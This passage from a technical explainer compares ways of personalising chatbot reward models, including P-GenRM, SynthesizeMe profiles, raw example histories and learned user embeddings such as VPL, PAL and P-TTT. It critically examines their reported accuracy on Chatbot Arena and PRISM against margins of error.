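P-GenRM uses the additive formula again, but both the attributes and their weights can change with each prompt. Suppose it gives Petra weights of 40% for brevity, 40% for plain language and 20% for accuracy. The long, plain answer about black holes scores 3, 9 and 8, and the short, technical one scores 9, 3 and 8, so both total 6.4. If the model writes 50%, 30% and 20%, the short answer wins by 7.0 to 5.8, so the prediction depends on which weights the model happens to write.

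### Training P-GenRM

Zhang and colleagues trained the model in three stages. In the first, OpenAI's o3 wrote example evaluations with access to users' past choices and stated preferences. The researchers filtered the examples and trained a Llama model to imitate those that remained.

The second stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO, the algorithm that POPI uses. The model now sees only a few past comparisons and must infer the stated preferences. It receives the reward:

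R = 0.5 × process reward + 1.0 × outcome reward

The outcome reward is 1 if the user's actual choice gets the higher score and 0 otherwise. For the process reward, a language-model judge rates from 0 to 1 how well the evaluation covers the user's stated preferences, and this rating is added at half weight. A wrong prediction whose evaluation covers the preferences perfectly therefore earns 0.5, less than the 1.0 for a correct prediction whose evaluation ignores them. Output in the wrong format loses 0.1.

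The process reward is meant to discourage evaluations that reach the right answer for the wrong reason. It is a less direct check when users have stated no preferences, because another language model then infers some from their past choices. The judge then compares one model's interpretation with another's, and both could contain the same mistake.

In the third stage, the model trains on a growing share of hard examples, in which the rejected answer is difficult to tell from the chosen one. The researchers drop the process reward here so that the model can explore a wider range of explanations. The table shows how leaving out parts of the training affected the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy, in percent.

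| Training | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| All three stages | 72.7 | 65.3 |
| No hard-example stage | 71.1 | 63.8 |
| No hard-example stage or process reward | 70.2 | 62.7 |
| No hard-example stage or outcome reward | 69.1 | 60.9 |
| Supervised stage only | 66.8 | 57.1 |
| No training | 56.4 | 52.0 |

On Chatbot Arena, the supervised stage raised the untrained model's accuracy by 10.4 points, and reinforcement learning added 4.3. On PRISM, reinforcement learning added more than the supervised stage, at 6.7 points compared with 5.0. The process reward added only about 1 point on each. Zhang and colleagues say that every component makes a significant difference, but the standard errors are about 1.5 to 2 points on Chatbot Arena and 0.6 to 0.9 on PRISM, so the benefit of the process reward is uncertain.

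### Does P-GenRM beat a shared reward model?

On PersonalRewardBench, adding SynthesizeMe's profiles to a fine-tuned reward model made no clear difference. P-GenRM did better than a fine-tuned reward model in Zhang and colleagues' own runs. Their figures differ slightly from those of Ryan and colleagues.

| | Arena 8B | Arena 70B | PRISM 8B | PRISM 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned reward model, no user information | 67.2 | 71.1 | 63.3 | 63.4 |
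| Fine-tuned, with SynthesizeMe | 69.8 | 72.1 | 62.8 | 63.7 |
| P-GenRM | 72.7 | 73.4 | 65.3 | 66.2 |

P-GenRM outperforms the reward model without user information by 2.0 to 2.8 points on PRISM, which is more than we would expect from chance. On Chatbot Arena, it leads by 5.5 points with the smaller model and 2.3 with the larger one, though the 2.3-point difference is within the margin of error.

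This comparison changes more than the user information. P-GenRM also writes out its reasoning, learned from o3's evaluations, and was trained on hard examples, all of which could make it better at recognising answers that most people like. The outcome reward doesn't distinguish general quality from personal taste. Isolating the effect of the profile would require training the same generative model in the same way without any user history.

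On Chatbot Arena, P-GenRM's accuracy was 59.8% with one past comparison, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. It therefore seems to make some use of the history, but the pattern is odd. With one comparison, it did 7 points worse than a reward model that had no information about the user, even though it could have learned the same general preferences. And if each comparison provides a little more evidence about the user, we wouldn't expect the third to add 8 points and the fourth to add nothing. Some of the difference may come from how well each version happened to train.

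Zhang and colleagues also tested P-GenRM on LaMP-QA, a dataset of questions from online forums, with three past interactions per user. P-GenRM had to rank six language models by how well they answered users' questions. The correct ranking was based on scores from three language models that had access to each user's requirements, two of which were also among the six being ranked. With the averaging described below, P-GenRM reached an average rank correlation of 0.638 over three subject areas, compared with 0.619 for the much larger Qwen3-235B. Swapping two adjacent models in just one of the three rankings, the smallest possible change, would shift the average by that much.

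### Averaging over samples and similar users

Because P-GenRM writes its criteria, it can produce different weights each time it evaluates the same pair. Zhang and colleagues use this variation by sampling several evaluations and averaging the scores. If half of the evaluations are based on Petra caring about length and half on her caring about vocabulary, the average reflects both possibilities.

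They also use evaluations based on similar users. They convert written profiles into lists of numbers and sort them into 50 groups, then adjust the centre of each group so that it helps to predict the members' choices. A new user joins the nearest group, and P-GenRM evaluates the answers again with the histories of the most similar users. The final score is:

score = average over the user's own evaluations + average over similar users' evaluations

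Each average counts equally however many evaluations it contains. With 16 of the user's own evaluations and 8 similar users, one similar user therefore counts for twice as much as one of the user's own evaluations. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter model:

| Own evaluations | Similar users | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 72.7 | 65.3 |
| 16 | 0 | 73.9 | 66.7 |
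| 32 | 0 | 75.6 | 67.7 |
| 16 | 8 | 75.9 | 68.1 |
| 16 | 16 | 72.6 | 64.6 |

Averaging raises accuracy by at most about 3 points, and 32 of the user's own evaluations do almost as well as the combination with 8 similar users. Similar users may help mainly by reducing the number of evaluations needed. Using 16 similar users instead of 8 removes the whole gain, perhaps because the additional users are less similar.

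Some or all of the 3-point gain from averaging may come from less noisy scoring rather than a better understanding of the user. A generative model's scores vary for reasons unrelated to personal taste, such as how highly it happens to rate an answer's accuracy, and averaging reduces that variation too. Averaging an unpersonalised generative model's scores in the same way would show how much of the gain comes from noise reduction.

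### Does one profile fit every situation?

In Zhang and colleagues' example, a user may want brief answers while driving and expressive ones in a casual chat. Suppose the user's weight on brevity is 1.5 in half of their conversations and −1.5 in the other half. A single weight averages to zero and cannot predict which answer the user prefers. A weight that depends on the situation gives the preferred answer an 82% chance when the two answers differ by one point in brevity.

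A fixed profile can handle this if it includes conditions, such as "wants short answers when driving". But adding conditions leaves less evidence for each weight. Five attributes in four situations require 20 weights instead of five, and a typical history has too few comparisons to estimate even five. Only two of Petra's six choices concern the law, and none concern recipes. If she asks for a recipe, a model that writes a new profile must either carry over her preferences from other subjects or guess what people usually want from recipes. The second option may improve accuracy, but it replaces her taste with the average taste for that situation.

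Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches by giving untrained models either SynthesizeMe's fixed profile or P-GenRM's instructions to write a new profile and criteria for each prompt.

| | Qwen3-8B, Arena | Qwen3-8B, PRISM | o3, Arena | o3, PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No profile | 61.8 | 55.0 | 64.5 | 56.3 |
| Fixed profile | 62.6 | 56.3 | 67.7 | 58.5 |
| New profile for each prompt | 64.2 | 58.0 | 69.1 | 63.9 |

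The new profiles did better in all four cases, but only o3's gain of 5.4 points on PRISM is clearly larger than the error. The other three gains are 1.4 to 1.7 points.

The PRISM comparison may also be unfair to the fixed profile. P-GenRM's printed instructions for this experiment include the user's description of how a chatbot should respond and the user's ratings of how much attributes such as factuality mattered in past choices. SynthesizeMe doesn't use this information, although PRISM provides it. The large gain may therefore come from what users said about themselves rather than from adapting the profile to the prompt. A fairer test would give the same information to the same model and vary only whether it sees the new prompt before writing the profile.

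Evidence that preferences depend on the situation is also indirect. Movva and colleagues found that an informal tone helps an answer win on Chatbot Arena and hurts it on PRISM, but the two datasets differ in their people as well as their conversations. In *iRULER* (2026), people wrote their own criteria for judging text and refined them after seeing them applied to real examples. This suggests that even a profile written by the user may need revision, but it doesn't show that the profile should change with every prompt.

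To illustrate how preferences vary, Zhang and colleagues print two profiles of one PRISM user, one for a request for music and one for a question about moral responsibility. The weights are similar. Helpfulness gets 30% in both, while factuality rises from 20% to 25% and fluency from 15% to 20%. The main change is that "philosophical engagement" replaces creativity and diversity. In the second profile, the model also writes that the user's weight on values "jumps to 30" for ethical topics, but then gives values 5%, down from 10% for music.

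## Does a written profile predict choices better than the raw examples?

A language model writes a profile from the user's history, so the profile can't contain more information about the user than the history does. Information theorists call this the data processing inequality:

I(profile; choice) ≤ I(history; choice)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing helps an ideal predictor predict another. A profile can therefore beat the raw examples only by making the information in the history easier for the reader to use, or by adding the writer's background knowledge, such as what people who ask legal questions usually want. A language model may need both kinds of help, although an ideal predictor would need neither.

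*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an encrypted message. The message contains as much information as the original text, because anyone with unlimited computing power could decode it, but an ordinary reader can use only the original. According to *Data Checklist* (2024), any feature calculated from a model's input likewise adds no information but can make the existing information more usable.

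A summary usually loses information. The twelve answers in Petra's history total 1,185 words. The three-word profile "likes short answers" saves the reader from having to find a pattern, but it omits that the short answers were also the plain ones. When she asks about black holes, a careful reader of the raw examples could still see that she may prefer either short answers or plain ones, while a reader of the profile would know only the first explanation.

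### SynthesizeMe with and without the profile

Ryan and colleagues tested the parts of SynthesizeMe separately, using Llama models as judges. Each model used profiles it had written itself. The table gives accuracy in percent. "Memory notes" are a simpler profile modelled on ChatGPT's memory feature. After each conversation, a language model adds up to five observations about the user to a list. The last two rows use the profile-writing instruction tuned with the 70-billion-parameter model.

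| Added to the judge's prompt | Arena 3B | Arena 8B | Arena 70B | PRISM 3B | PRISM 8B | PRISM 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.2 | 53.7 | 56.7 | 51.7 | 52.8 | 54.4 |
| Memory notes | 52.3 | 58.1 | 57.6 | 50.9 | 54.2 | 54.2 |
| Profile | 50.9 | 57.4 | 53.7 | 51.1 | 53.7 | 53.8 |
| Selected examples | 53.2 | 55.1 | 62.0 | 51.7 | 54.9 | 57.8 |
| Profile and examples | 52.5 | 57.9 | 62.0 | 51.5 | 53.3 | 57.0 |
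| Profile, 70B's instruction | 54.8 | 59.2 | – | 52.2 | 55.0 | – |
| Profile, 70B's instruction, and examples | 54.8 | 61.6 | – | 52.1 | 55.2 | – |

With the largest model, the judge did no better with the profile alone than with no user information, while the examples alone raised accuracy by 5.3 points on Chatbot Arena and 3.4 on PRISM. Adding the profile to the examples made no difference on Chatbot Arena and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on PRISM.

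Ryan and colleagues' headline result is that SynthesizeMe improves a judge by up to 4.4% on Chatbot Arena and 3.41% on PRISM, but both gains come from a judge that was given examples alone, without a profile. On Chatbot Arena, that judge scored 62.0%, compared with 57.6% when it was given memory notes. On PRISM, it scored 57.8%, compared with 54.4% when it was given nothing. These gains are therefore evidence that a user's past choices help a judge, but they don't show that the profile does.

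The "examples" aren't entirely raw, however, because SynthesizeMe selects them based on how well they work on the validation comparisons and attaches the model's reasoning to many of them. A judge that reads "not a specialist, so prefers everyday words" beside Petra's vaccine question already has a small piece of a profile. The test therefore shows only that a separate summary adds little to annotated examples, and written descriptions could still be useful.

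### Which differences are larger than chance?

The 95% interval for a single judge is about ±4 points on Chatbot Arena and ±1.25 on PRISM. If the errors are independent, the margin for the difference between two judges is about ±5.7 points on Chatbot Arena and ±1.8 on PRISM.

The real margins may be wider. Every judge's score on Chatbot Arena corresponds to a whole number of correct predictions out of 568, while the reward models' scores fit a total of 284, so the judges probably saw each pair twice, with the answers in both orders. Two predictions about the same pair aren't independent, and counting each pair once would widen the margins to about ±8 points on Chatbot Arena and ±2.5 on PRISM. But all the methods predict the same choices, which usually makes the difference between two methods less noisy than the separate intervals suggest.

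For the largest model, the PRISM results are fairly secure even with the wider margins. The model scores 3.4 points higher with examples than with neither examples nor a profile, and 3.9 points higher with examples than with a profile. On Chatbot Arena, the examples' 8.3-point lead over the profile is about the size of the wider margin, and their 5.3-point lead over having neither is within even the narrower one. The model scores lower with a profile than with neither, by 3.0 points on Chatbot Arena and 0.5 on PRISM, but these differences could easily be chance, so there is no good evidence that profiles harm this model's performance.

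### Smaller judges

The evidence for profiles is stronger with the 8-billion-parameter model. When this model used the larger model's instruction, its profiles alone reached 59.2% on Chatbot Arena, compared with 55.1% for examples alone and 61.6% for both together. The combination scored 7.9 points above the judge with no user information, a larger gain than with the 70-billion-parameter model. On PRISM, profiles and examples tied at about 55%, and using both added 0.3 points.

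On Chatbot Arena, the combination's lead over using neither the profile nor the examples is larger than the narrower margin and close to the wider one. The profile's 4.0-point lead over the examples is smaller than both margins. We can therefore say with some confidence that the full method helped this model, but not that the profile was better than the examples.

In Ryan and colleagues' results, the best version of SynthesizeMe includes examples in four of the six combinations of model and dataset. They write that it does in all six, but with the 3-billion-parameter model, the profile alone ties with the profile plus examples on Chatbot Arena and leads by 0.1 points on PRISM. Neither of these profile-only scores is much higher than the model's score with no user information.

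The overall pattern may arise because the best form of user information depends on the model using it. The largest model can find patterns in the examples itself, so a summary only removes detail. The 8-billion-parameter model is less able to do this and benefits from having the pattern stated. The smallest model can't make much use of either. Consistent with this, on Chatbot Arena, examples lowered the smallest model's score by 1.1 points compared with no user information, but raised the middle model's by 1.4 and the largest model's by 5.3. On PRISM, the gains were zero, 2.1 and 3.4 points, respectively.

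But the larger model's instruction, which Ryan and colleagues tuned on PRISM users, may also have added background information that the judge lacked when given only examples. The smaller model's improvement could come partly from information about what chatbot users generally like. The experiment also changes the model that writes the profiles and the model that reads them at the same time, so we can't tell whether the larger model is better at reading examples or worse at writing useful profiles.

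### Other models

When Ryan and colleagues test Qwen, GPT and Gemini models, they give the judge either no user information or the full SynthesizeMe prompt, which contains both the profile and the examples.

| Judge | Arena, nothing | Arena, full prompt | PRISM, nothing | PRISM, full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 61.4 | 61.8 | 55.1 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 60.7 | 63.9 | 56.3 | 57.4 |
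| Qwen3-32B | 62.2 | 64.7 | 56.2 | 56.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.9 | 61.8 | 56.1 | 58.9 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 63.2 | 64.6 | 57.0 | 57.8 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 67.3 | 66.7 | 56.7 | 58.4 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 68.1 | 66.4 | 56.5 | 57.8 |

The average improvement is 1.0 points on Chatbot Arena and 1.3 on PRISM, much smaller than the best Llama improvements. The full prompt raised accuracy for all seven models on PRISM but lowered it for both Gemini-2.5 models on Chatbot Arena. Because the prompt always contains examples, we can't tell from the table whether any of the improvement comes from the profile.

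The three statistically significant gains, all from tests with five runs per model, are Qwen3-30B-A3B's on both datasets and Qwen3-8B's on PRISM. The Chatbot Arena intervals extend only about one to two points on either side, far too narrow to include the uncertainty from having 284 comparisons, so they must mainly reflect how much the judge varies from run to run. A significant result therefore means the full prompt reliably helps on these particular comparisons, but results could differ for a new group of users.

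### Raw comparisons as a baseline

In a second set of experiments, Zhang and colleagues ran untrained Llama 3.1 judges as baselines for P-GenRM. They prompted the judges with several kinds of user information, including unsummarised comparisons.

| Added to the judge's prompt | Arena 8B | Arena 70B | PRISM 8B | PRISM 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.4 | 57.0 | 52.0 | 54.0 |
| Raw comparisons | 58.5 | 58.7 | 56.2 | 57.1 |
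| SynthesizeMe | 61.1 | 63.1 | 54.7 | 58.2 |
| P-GenRM's instructions | 62.2 | 65.6 | 58.3 | 61.6 |

SynthesizeMe beats the raw comparisons in three of the four settings, by 1.1 to 4.5 points, and loses by 1.5 points with the smaller model on PRISM. None of these differences is as large as twice its standard error, so the results slightly favor SynthesizeMe but don't establish that it is better.

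They also don't show that a profile is better than examples, because SynthesizeMe's prompts contain both. If the raw-comparison prompt contained only three random comparisons, as P-GenRM's does, SynthesizeMe also had the advantage that it could draw on more of the history and select examples that had helped to predict other choices.

These results also suggest that smaller models can use raw examples. Raw examples helped the smaller judge slightly more than the larger one, with gains of 2.2 points versus 1.6 on Chatbot Arena and 4.2 versus 3.1 on PRISM. Ryan and colleagues found the opposite with selected examples.

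The last row of the table is better evidence that writing about the user can help. With P-GenRM's instructions, the judge writes a profile and criteria while the past comparisons stay in the prompt. On PRISM, it also has the users' stated preferences. Chatbot Arena has no stated preferences, yet the larger judge did 6.9 points better on it than with raw comparisons alone, about 2.6 times the standard error of the difference. The written description probably helped the judge use the same history. However, scoring answers against explicit criteria could also improve a judge that knows nothing about the user, and no baseline uses criteria without user information.

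*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports a similar difficulty in using user information. Reward models reached 70–75% accuracy on its test without any user information and 98–99% when given the user's actual criteria for the answer. Adding what the paper calls the raw user profile did not close this gap, but a method with a separate planning step made better use of the profile. A summary of the user's history is unlikely to close the whole gap, because the actual criteria may include requirements the user had never revealed before.

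Fine-tuned reward models with no user information still beat all these untrained judges, so the judges are useful for comparing forms of user information but are not the best available scorers.

### Measuring usable information

A fairer way to compare profiles with examples is to train a separate reader for each. Sorensen and colleagues did this with the same measure they used when grouping raters, the drop in a model's loss when it has information about the rater. It is a form of V-information, which Xu and colleagues introduced to describe how much information a limited reader can use. Let V be the set of readers available, x the item to rate, y the person's rating and z some information about that person. We first define the remaining uncertainty:

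H_V(y | x, z) = the lowest average of −log f(y; x, z) that any reader f in V can achieve

Here f(y; x, z) is the probability that the reader gives to the person's actual rating. The usable information in z is the reduction in uncertainty when the reader has it:

I_V(z → y | x) = H_V(y | x) − H_V(y | x, z)

A profile can predict choices better than the examples it came from when V is a limited set of readers. If V contained every possible reader, this quantity would be ordinary mutual information, and the profile could never do better than the examples.

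To estimate these quantities, Sorensen and colleagues fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model once for each kind of information and once without any. They tested each version on people who weren't in its training data and repeated the procedure with five random splits of the raters. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the profiles, without being trained for the task. The share of information that a profile keeps is then:

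share kept = I_V(profile → y | x) / I_V(examples → y | x)

On OpinionQA, raw examples predicted people's answers better than a written profile did. The average loss was 0.987 with no information about the person, 0.870 with a profile and 0.829 with up to 32 of their earlier answers. The profile therefore provided 0.117 units of usable information, 74% of the 0.158 provided by the examples. The three losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 42% and 44%, respectively, for the person's actual answer.

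| Usable information | OpinionQA | Hate speech | DICES | ValuePrism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 examples | 0.081 | 0.047 | 0.066 | 0.212 |
| 8 examples | 0.117 | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.261 |
| Maximum number of examples | 0.158 | 0.079 | 0.105 | 0.305 |
| Profile | 0.117 | 0.060 | 0.074 | 0.286 |
| Share kept by profile | 74% | 76% | 71% | 94% |
| All demographics | 0.128 | 0.003 | 0.002 | – |

Profiles kept over 70% of the usable information on all four datasets, but never beat the full set of examples (up to 16 for DICES and up to 32 for the others). A profile was as informative as about eight examples on OpinionQA, between four and eight on the hate speech data and DICES, and slightly more than 16 on ValuePrism.

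The profiles may have drawn on more of each person's history than the raw examples did. Sorensen and colleagues write in one place that the profile writer used the same examples as the reader, and in another that it used the whole history set aside for it, which on DICES would be about 200 ratings for the average person. If the second description is right, a summary of about 200 ratings was less useful than 16 raw ones.

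### What the writer leaves out

ValuePrism shows that a reader can learn more from a sufficiently accurate description than from examples. Each "rater" in the dataset is really a value, right or duty, and the reader got 0.358 units of information from its name alone, compared with 0.305 from 32 examples. This doesn't contradict the data processing inequality, because the name doesn't come from the examples. The result suggests that the inferred profiles fall short because the writer fails to identify exactly what matters, not because the reader can't use text.

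The quality of the profile also depends heavily on the model that writes it. On the hate speech data, profiles written by the 9-billion-parameter Gemma kept 18% of the usable information, compared with 33% for the 27-billion-parameter version and 76% for Gemini. On DICES, predictions were slightly worse with profiles from either Gemma model than with no user information. In theory, V-information can't be negative, because predictors in V can always ignore the user information. But the estimate can fall below zero because a trained model has to learn when to ignore it from limited data.

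Some information may be hard to put into a profile. Sorensen and colleagues trained reader models to predict people's written explanations of their opinions. Examples of a person's earlier explanations helped, but profiles and demographics did not help significantly. The researchers point out that examples also show a person's phrasing and typical length, which a list of values leaves out. This was their smallest dataset, so the model may have had too little training. Still, a reward model could have a similar problem if a user cares about a rhythm or tone that is easier to recognise than to describe.

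The 70% figure does not carry over directly to chatbot answers. The four datasets contain survey answers and ratings of single items, while a reward model has to predict a choice between two answers. The histories are also longer than a few choices, averaging at least 20 ratings per person. In each case, the model that read the profiles or examples had been trained on data from many other people, so it had learned how much to rely on that form of information. A prompted judge lacks this training and may treat a speculative profile as fact. Training can also make profiles work better than raw examples, as it did for PLUS on the simulated users of UF-P.

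### Longer histories

Ryan and colleagues measured how SynthesizeMe's accuracy changes with the length of a user's history. For each number N from 2 to 15, they gave the method N randomly chosen comparisons from each Chatbot Arena user who had at least N, and used the 70-billion-parameter Llama as the judge. Accuracy rose by almost 0.8 points for each additional comparison, or about 10 points over the whole range. Five comparisons were enough for the method to beat the same judge without user information.

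Part of this increase could come from a change in which users are tested. Only users with more than 20 comparisons have 15 available for the history, and the median Chatbot Arena user has seven. The scores for long histories therefore come from a small group of frequent users, who may be easier to predict for other reasons. Testing the same frequent users at every history length would remove this problem.

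Accuracy did not rise in the same way on PRISM. Ryan and colleagues suggest that additional PRISM comparisons mostly come from longer conversations about the same subject, whereas a Chatbot Arena user with 15 comparisons may have asked about 15 different things. If so, more choices of the same kind would add little, as in Petra's case. P-GenRM's accuracy on Chatbot Arena also stopped rising after three comparisons.

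In Sorensen and colleagues' data, the benefit of each additional example declines steadily. The first four examples on OpinionQA add about 0.020 units of usable information each, while the last 16 add about 0.001 each. A profile saves little space when there are only a few examples, which a model can easily read in full. It is more useful when further examples still add some information, but too little to justify the space they take up.

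Raw examples add computation because the judge must process them each time it scores a new answer. Zhang and colleagues note that even three past comparisons make P-GenRM's input long, and that processing this input accounts for most of the delay. If each comparison has two 300-word answers, 50 comparisons contain 30,000 words, which a 100-word profile could replace. A developer can reduce the computation by storing the processed examples or by picking only a few of them, but both options make the system more complex.

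We would therefore expect profiles to have the best chance of beating raw examples when histories are long, but almost all the evidence about chatbot users comes from short ones. Ryan and colleagues typically had fewer than 25 comparisons per user. They expect companies to collect data over hundreds of conversations, but say that no academic dataset of that kind existed. Their length experiment used the profile and the examples together, so it doesn't show whether the profile becomes more useful relative to the examples as the history grows.

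### Profiles and demographics

Unlike a profile, demographic information doesn't come from the user's past choices, so it can add information that those choices don't contain. On OpinionQA, all of a person's demographic answers together provided slightly more usable information than the profile, mainly because they included political ideology and party. Using both gave 0.158 units, as much as 32 examples. Of the five datasets with demographic data, OpinionQA was the only one where demographics beat the profile. On the hate speech data and DICES, demographics provided almost no information, and adding them to the profile didn't help.

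For chatbot answers, the clearest comparison comes from Zhang and colleagues' judges on PRISM. Demographics such as age, religion and country raised accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.4 points over a judge that reasoned without user information. Raw comparisons from the user's past choices did about 3 points better than demographics with both sizes of model, a difference well beyond the standard errors.

Ryan and colleagues reach the same conclusion, but their results are mixed. With the largest Llama, the judge given demographics scored 53.9% on PRISM, compared with 57.8% for the judge given SynthesizeMe's examples. With the smallest, which has 3 billion parameters, the demographic judge scored 55.0% and beat every version of SynthesizeMe by at least 2.7 points. However, SynthesizeMe's judge is instructed to reason in writing before it chooses, while the demographic judge must answer immediately.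 The smallest model may reason badly enough that answering immediately is an advantage, in which case the demographics themselves might contribute little.

Users can also supply new information by saying what they want. In a preliminary test on 15% of PRISM, Zhang and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 different kinds of information about the user. Accuracy was 62.4% with no user information, 63.3% with demographics, 64.0% when o3 first inferred a profile, and 64.2% with the user's own description of how a chatbot should respond. Combining the inferred profile with that description and the user's ratings of what mattered in past answers gave 66.2%. They report no error bars for this test, so how the individual kinds of information rank is uncertain.

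## How do written profiles compare with learned user embeddings?

A written profile leaves out any part of a user's taste that its writer fails to notice or can't name. A user embedding represents taste without putting it into words. One network calculates the embedding's numbers from the user's history, and a reward model uses them directly. Embeddings are also easier to train than profiles because they don't require reinforcement learning. However, a model must first learn from many other users how to interpret the numbers.

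Some numerical methods go further and adjust the reward model's weights for each user. Like written profiles, they all start from a short history of comparisons.

### Variational preference learning

Variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues introduced, infers a hidden vector z for each user. Ryan and colleagues describe the calculation as follows:

1. A language model with fixed weights converts both answers in each past comparison into lists of numbers.
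2. A small network combines the winner's list with the loser's, and another network combines the results from all the comparisons.
3. The output is a mean μ and a variance s² for each number in z.
4. The reward model attaches z to its own representation of a new answer and calculates a score.

During training, VPL draws z at random from the normal distribution with that mean and variance. In testing, it uses the mean. The loss is:

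loss = −log σ(r(x, winner | z) − r(x, loser | z)) + β × KL(N(μ, s²) ‖ N(0, 1))

The first part is the usual Bradley-Terry penalty. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far this user's distribution is from a standard one shared by all users, and β sets its weight. For a single number in z, the divergence is ½(μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²). It is about 0.60 when μ = 1 and s² = 0.5, and zero when μ = 0 and s² = 1. The KL term discourages extreme conclusions from a few choices.

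The KL penalty can also remove the personalisation altogether. If using a user's history reduces the prediction loss by less than it increases the penalty, training pushes every user's distribution towards the standard one. The vector z then contains no information about the user, and VPL becomes a shared reward model. Statisticians call this posterior collapse, and Lee and colleagues argue that VPL is prone to it when users have given little feedback.

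### Prototypes and reward factorisation

The Pluralistic Alignment Framework (PAL) places each user among a few prototypes, which are learned lists of numbers p_1 to p_K. The user has a weight for each prototype, and the weights are never negative and add up to 1. The weighted average of the prototypes is the user's "ideal point", and an answer scores higher the better its own list of numbers f(x, y) matches that point:

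r_u(x, y) = f(x, y) · (w_u,1·p_1 + … + w_u,K·p_K)

The user's score for an answer is a weighted average of the prototypes' scores. If one prototype gives an answer 2 points and another gives it −1, a user with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 gives it 1.1. Ryan and colleagues used two prototypes, so a single number distinguishes one user from another.

PAL in this form is a case of reward factorisation, in which all users share a set of reward functions and differ only in their weights:

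r_u(x, y) = w_u,1·φ_1(x, y) + … + w_u,K·φ_K(x, y)

For a new user, methods such as LoRe and PReF keep the functions φ fixed and search for the weights that best explain the history. They minimise

−Σ_i log σ(Σ_k w_u,k·Δφ_k,i)

where Δφ_k,i is the difference between the winner's and the loser's score on function k in comparison i. This does not solve the attribution problem, because Petra's six choices still don't determine how to divide her weight between shortness and plain words.

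Lee and colleagues' method, variational reward factorisation (VRF), also accounts for uncertainty. It converts each past comparison into a normal distribution and gives more weight to those with lower variance. For example, if one comparison gives an estimate of 1 with a variance of 1, and another gives 3 with a variance of 0.25, the combined estimate is 2.6. For each user, VRF then gives more weight to the shared reward functions whose distributions are closest to the user's.

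VRF's training loss also lowers the confidence of a prediction when the reward functions disagree. Suppose there are two equally weighted functions, and one favours answer A by 3 points while the other favours answer B by 1 point. On average they favour A by 1 point, which would normally give A a 73% chance of winning, but VRF lowers this to 65%. This correction doesn't change the predicted winner, so it can improve pairwise accuracy only by changing what the model learns. Lee and colleagues report that VRF outperformed VPL, PAL, LoRe and PReF on three datasets, including PRISM.

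### Group preference optimisation

Group preference optimisation (GPO) predicts a choice directly from embedded examples. A language model converts each past comparison into a list of numbers, and GPO adds a label for the winner. A small transformer, the kind of network that language models use, takes the labelled comparisons and an unlabelled target comparison and predicts the missing label. Training on many users teaches it to predict a user's choices from their history of comparisons. Its weights then stay fixed, so a new user only has to supply a history.

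GPO originally predicted how groups of people would answer survey questions. Ryan and colleagues adapted it to predict which of two answers a user will prefer. Their version doesn't score each answer separately, so choosing the best of 16 drafts would require repeated comparisons.

### Adjusting the reward model's weights

The most direct way to personalise a reward model is to continue training it on the user's history, but with a handful of comparisons it may fit accidents. Meta-learning reduces this risk by looking for starting weights from which a small adjustment works well:

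w_u = w_0 − α × (gradient of the loss on the user's history)

Training changes w_0 so that the adjusted weights w_u predict the user's other comparisons. According to Wang and colleagues, Meta Reward Modeling (MRM) applies this idea to a small set of weights that combine shared reward functions.

Wang and colleagues' own method is preference-aligned test-time training (P-TTT). They developed it after finding that reward models given raw examples often failed to use the information about which answer had won. P-TTT starts from a matrix of shared weights W_0 inside the reward model and changes it once for each past comparison:

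W_i = W_(i−1) + η·v·(k_i⁺ − k_i⁻)ᵀ

Here k_i⁺ and k_i⁻ are the model's internal representations of the winner and the loser, v is a learned direction associated with higher rewards, and η is the step size. The method makes such changes in every sixth layer. After the last comparison, the reward model scores new answers using the final weights, without the history in its input. Keeping the history changed accuracy by less than half a point.

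The effect is easiest to see in a simplified model with one adjusted layer. If v_r is the list of weights that produces the final score, the user's history changes the score of a new answer by:

η·(v_r · v)·Σ_i (k_i⁺ − k_i⁻) · k_new

When v_r and v point in similar directions, an answer gains points if it resembles the past winners more than the past losers. Suppose the model represented an answer by only two numbers, one for being short and one for using plain words. Each of Petra's six choices would add (1, 1), for a total of (6, 6). The short, technical answer about black holes is (1, 0) and the long, plain one is (0, 1), so P-TTT would add the same number of points to both. A real model uses thousands of numbers, and incidental differences between the answers would break the tie.

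The formula also shows that the user affects a layer only through one list of numbers, the sum of the differences between winners and losers. This makes P-TTT more like a user embedding than its description as a way of changing weights suggests.

### Results with Chatbot Arena and PRISM users

Ryan and colleagues tested GPO, VPL and PAL on the same people as SynthesizeMe. Hardware limits prevented them from running VPL or PAL with the largest model. The table gives pairwise accuracy in percent.

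| | Arena 3B | Arena 8B | Arena 70B | PRISM 3B | PRISM 8B | PRISM 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPO | 53.9 | 56.7 | 58.1 | 55.3 | 56.5 | 55.7 |
| VPL | 56.7 | 54.9 | – | 58.3 | 58.2 | – |
| PAL | 60.6 | 56.7 | – | 56.8 | 54.2 | – |
| Judge, best profile alone | 54.8 | 59.2 | 53.7 | 52.2 | 55.0 | 53.8 |
| Judge, best version of SynthesizeMe | 54.8 | 61.6 | 62.0 | 52.2 | 55.2 | 57.8 |
| Fine-tuned reward model, no user information | 69.0 | 68.3 | 71.5 | 61.7 | 64.3 | 63.5 |

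Ryan and colleagues claim that SynthesizeMe beats other personalised reward models by up to 4.93 points. That figure comes from the 8-billion-parameter model on Chatbot Arena, where the margin of error is larger than the difference. On PRISM, where the margins of error are narrower, the best numerical method beats the written profile at all three model sizes, by 6.0, 3.3 and 1.8 points. With the largest model on PRISM, SynthesizeMe beats GPO only when the judge's prompt includes past comparisons, whether or not it also includes a profile.

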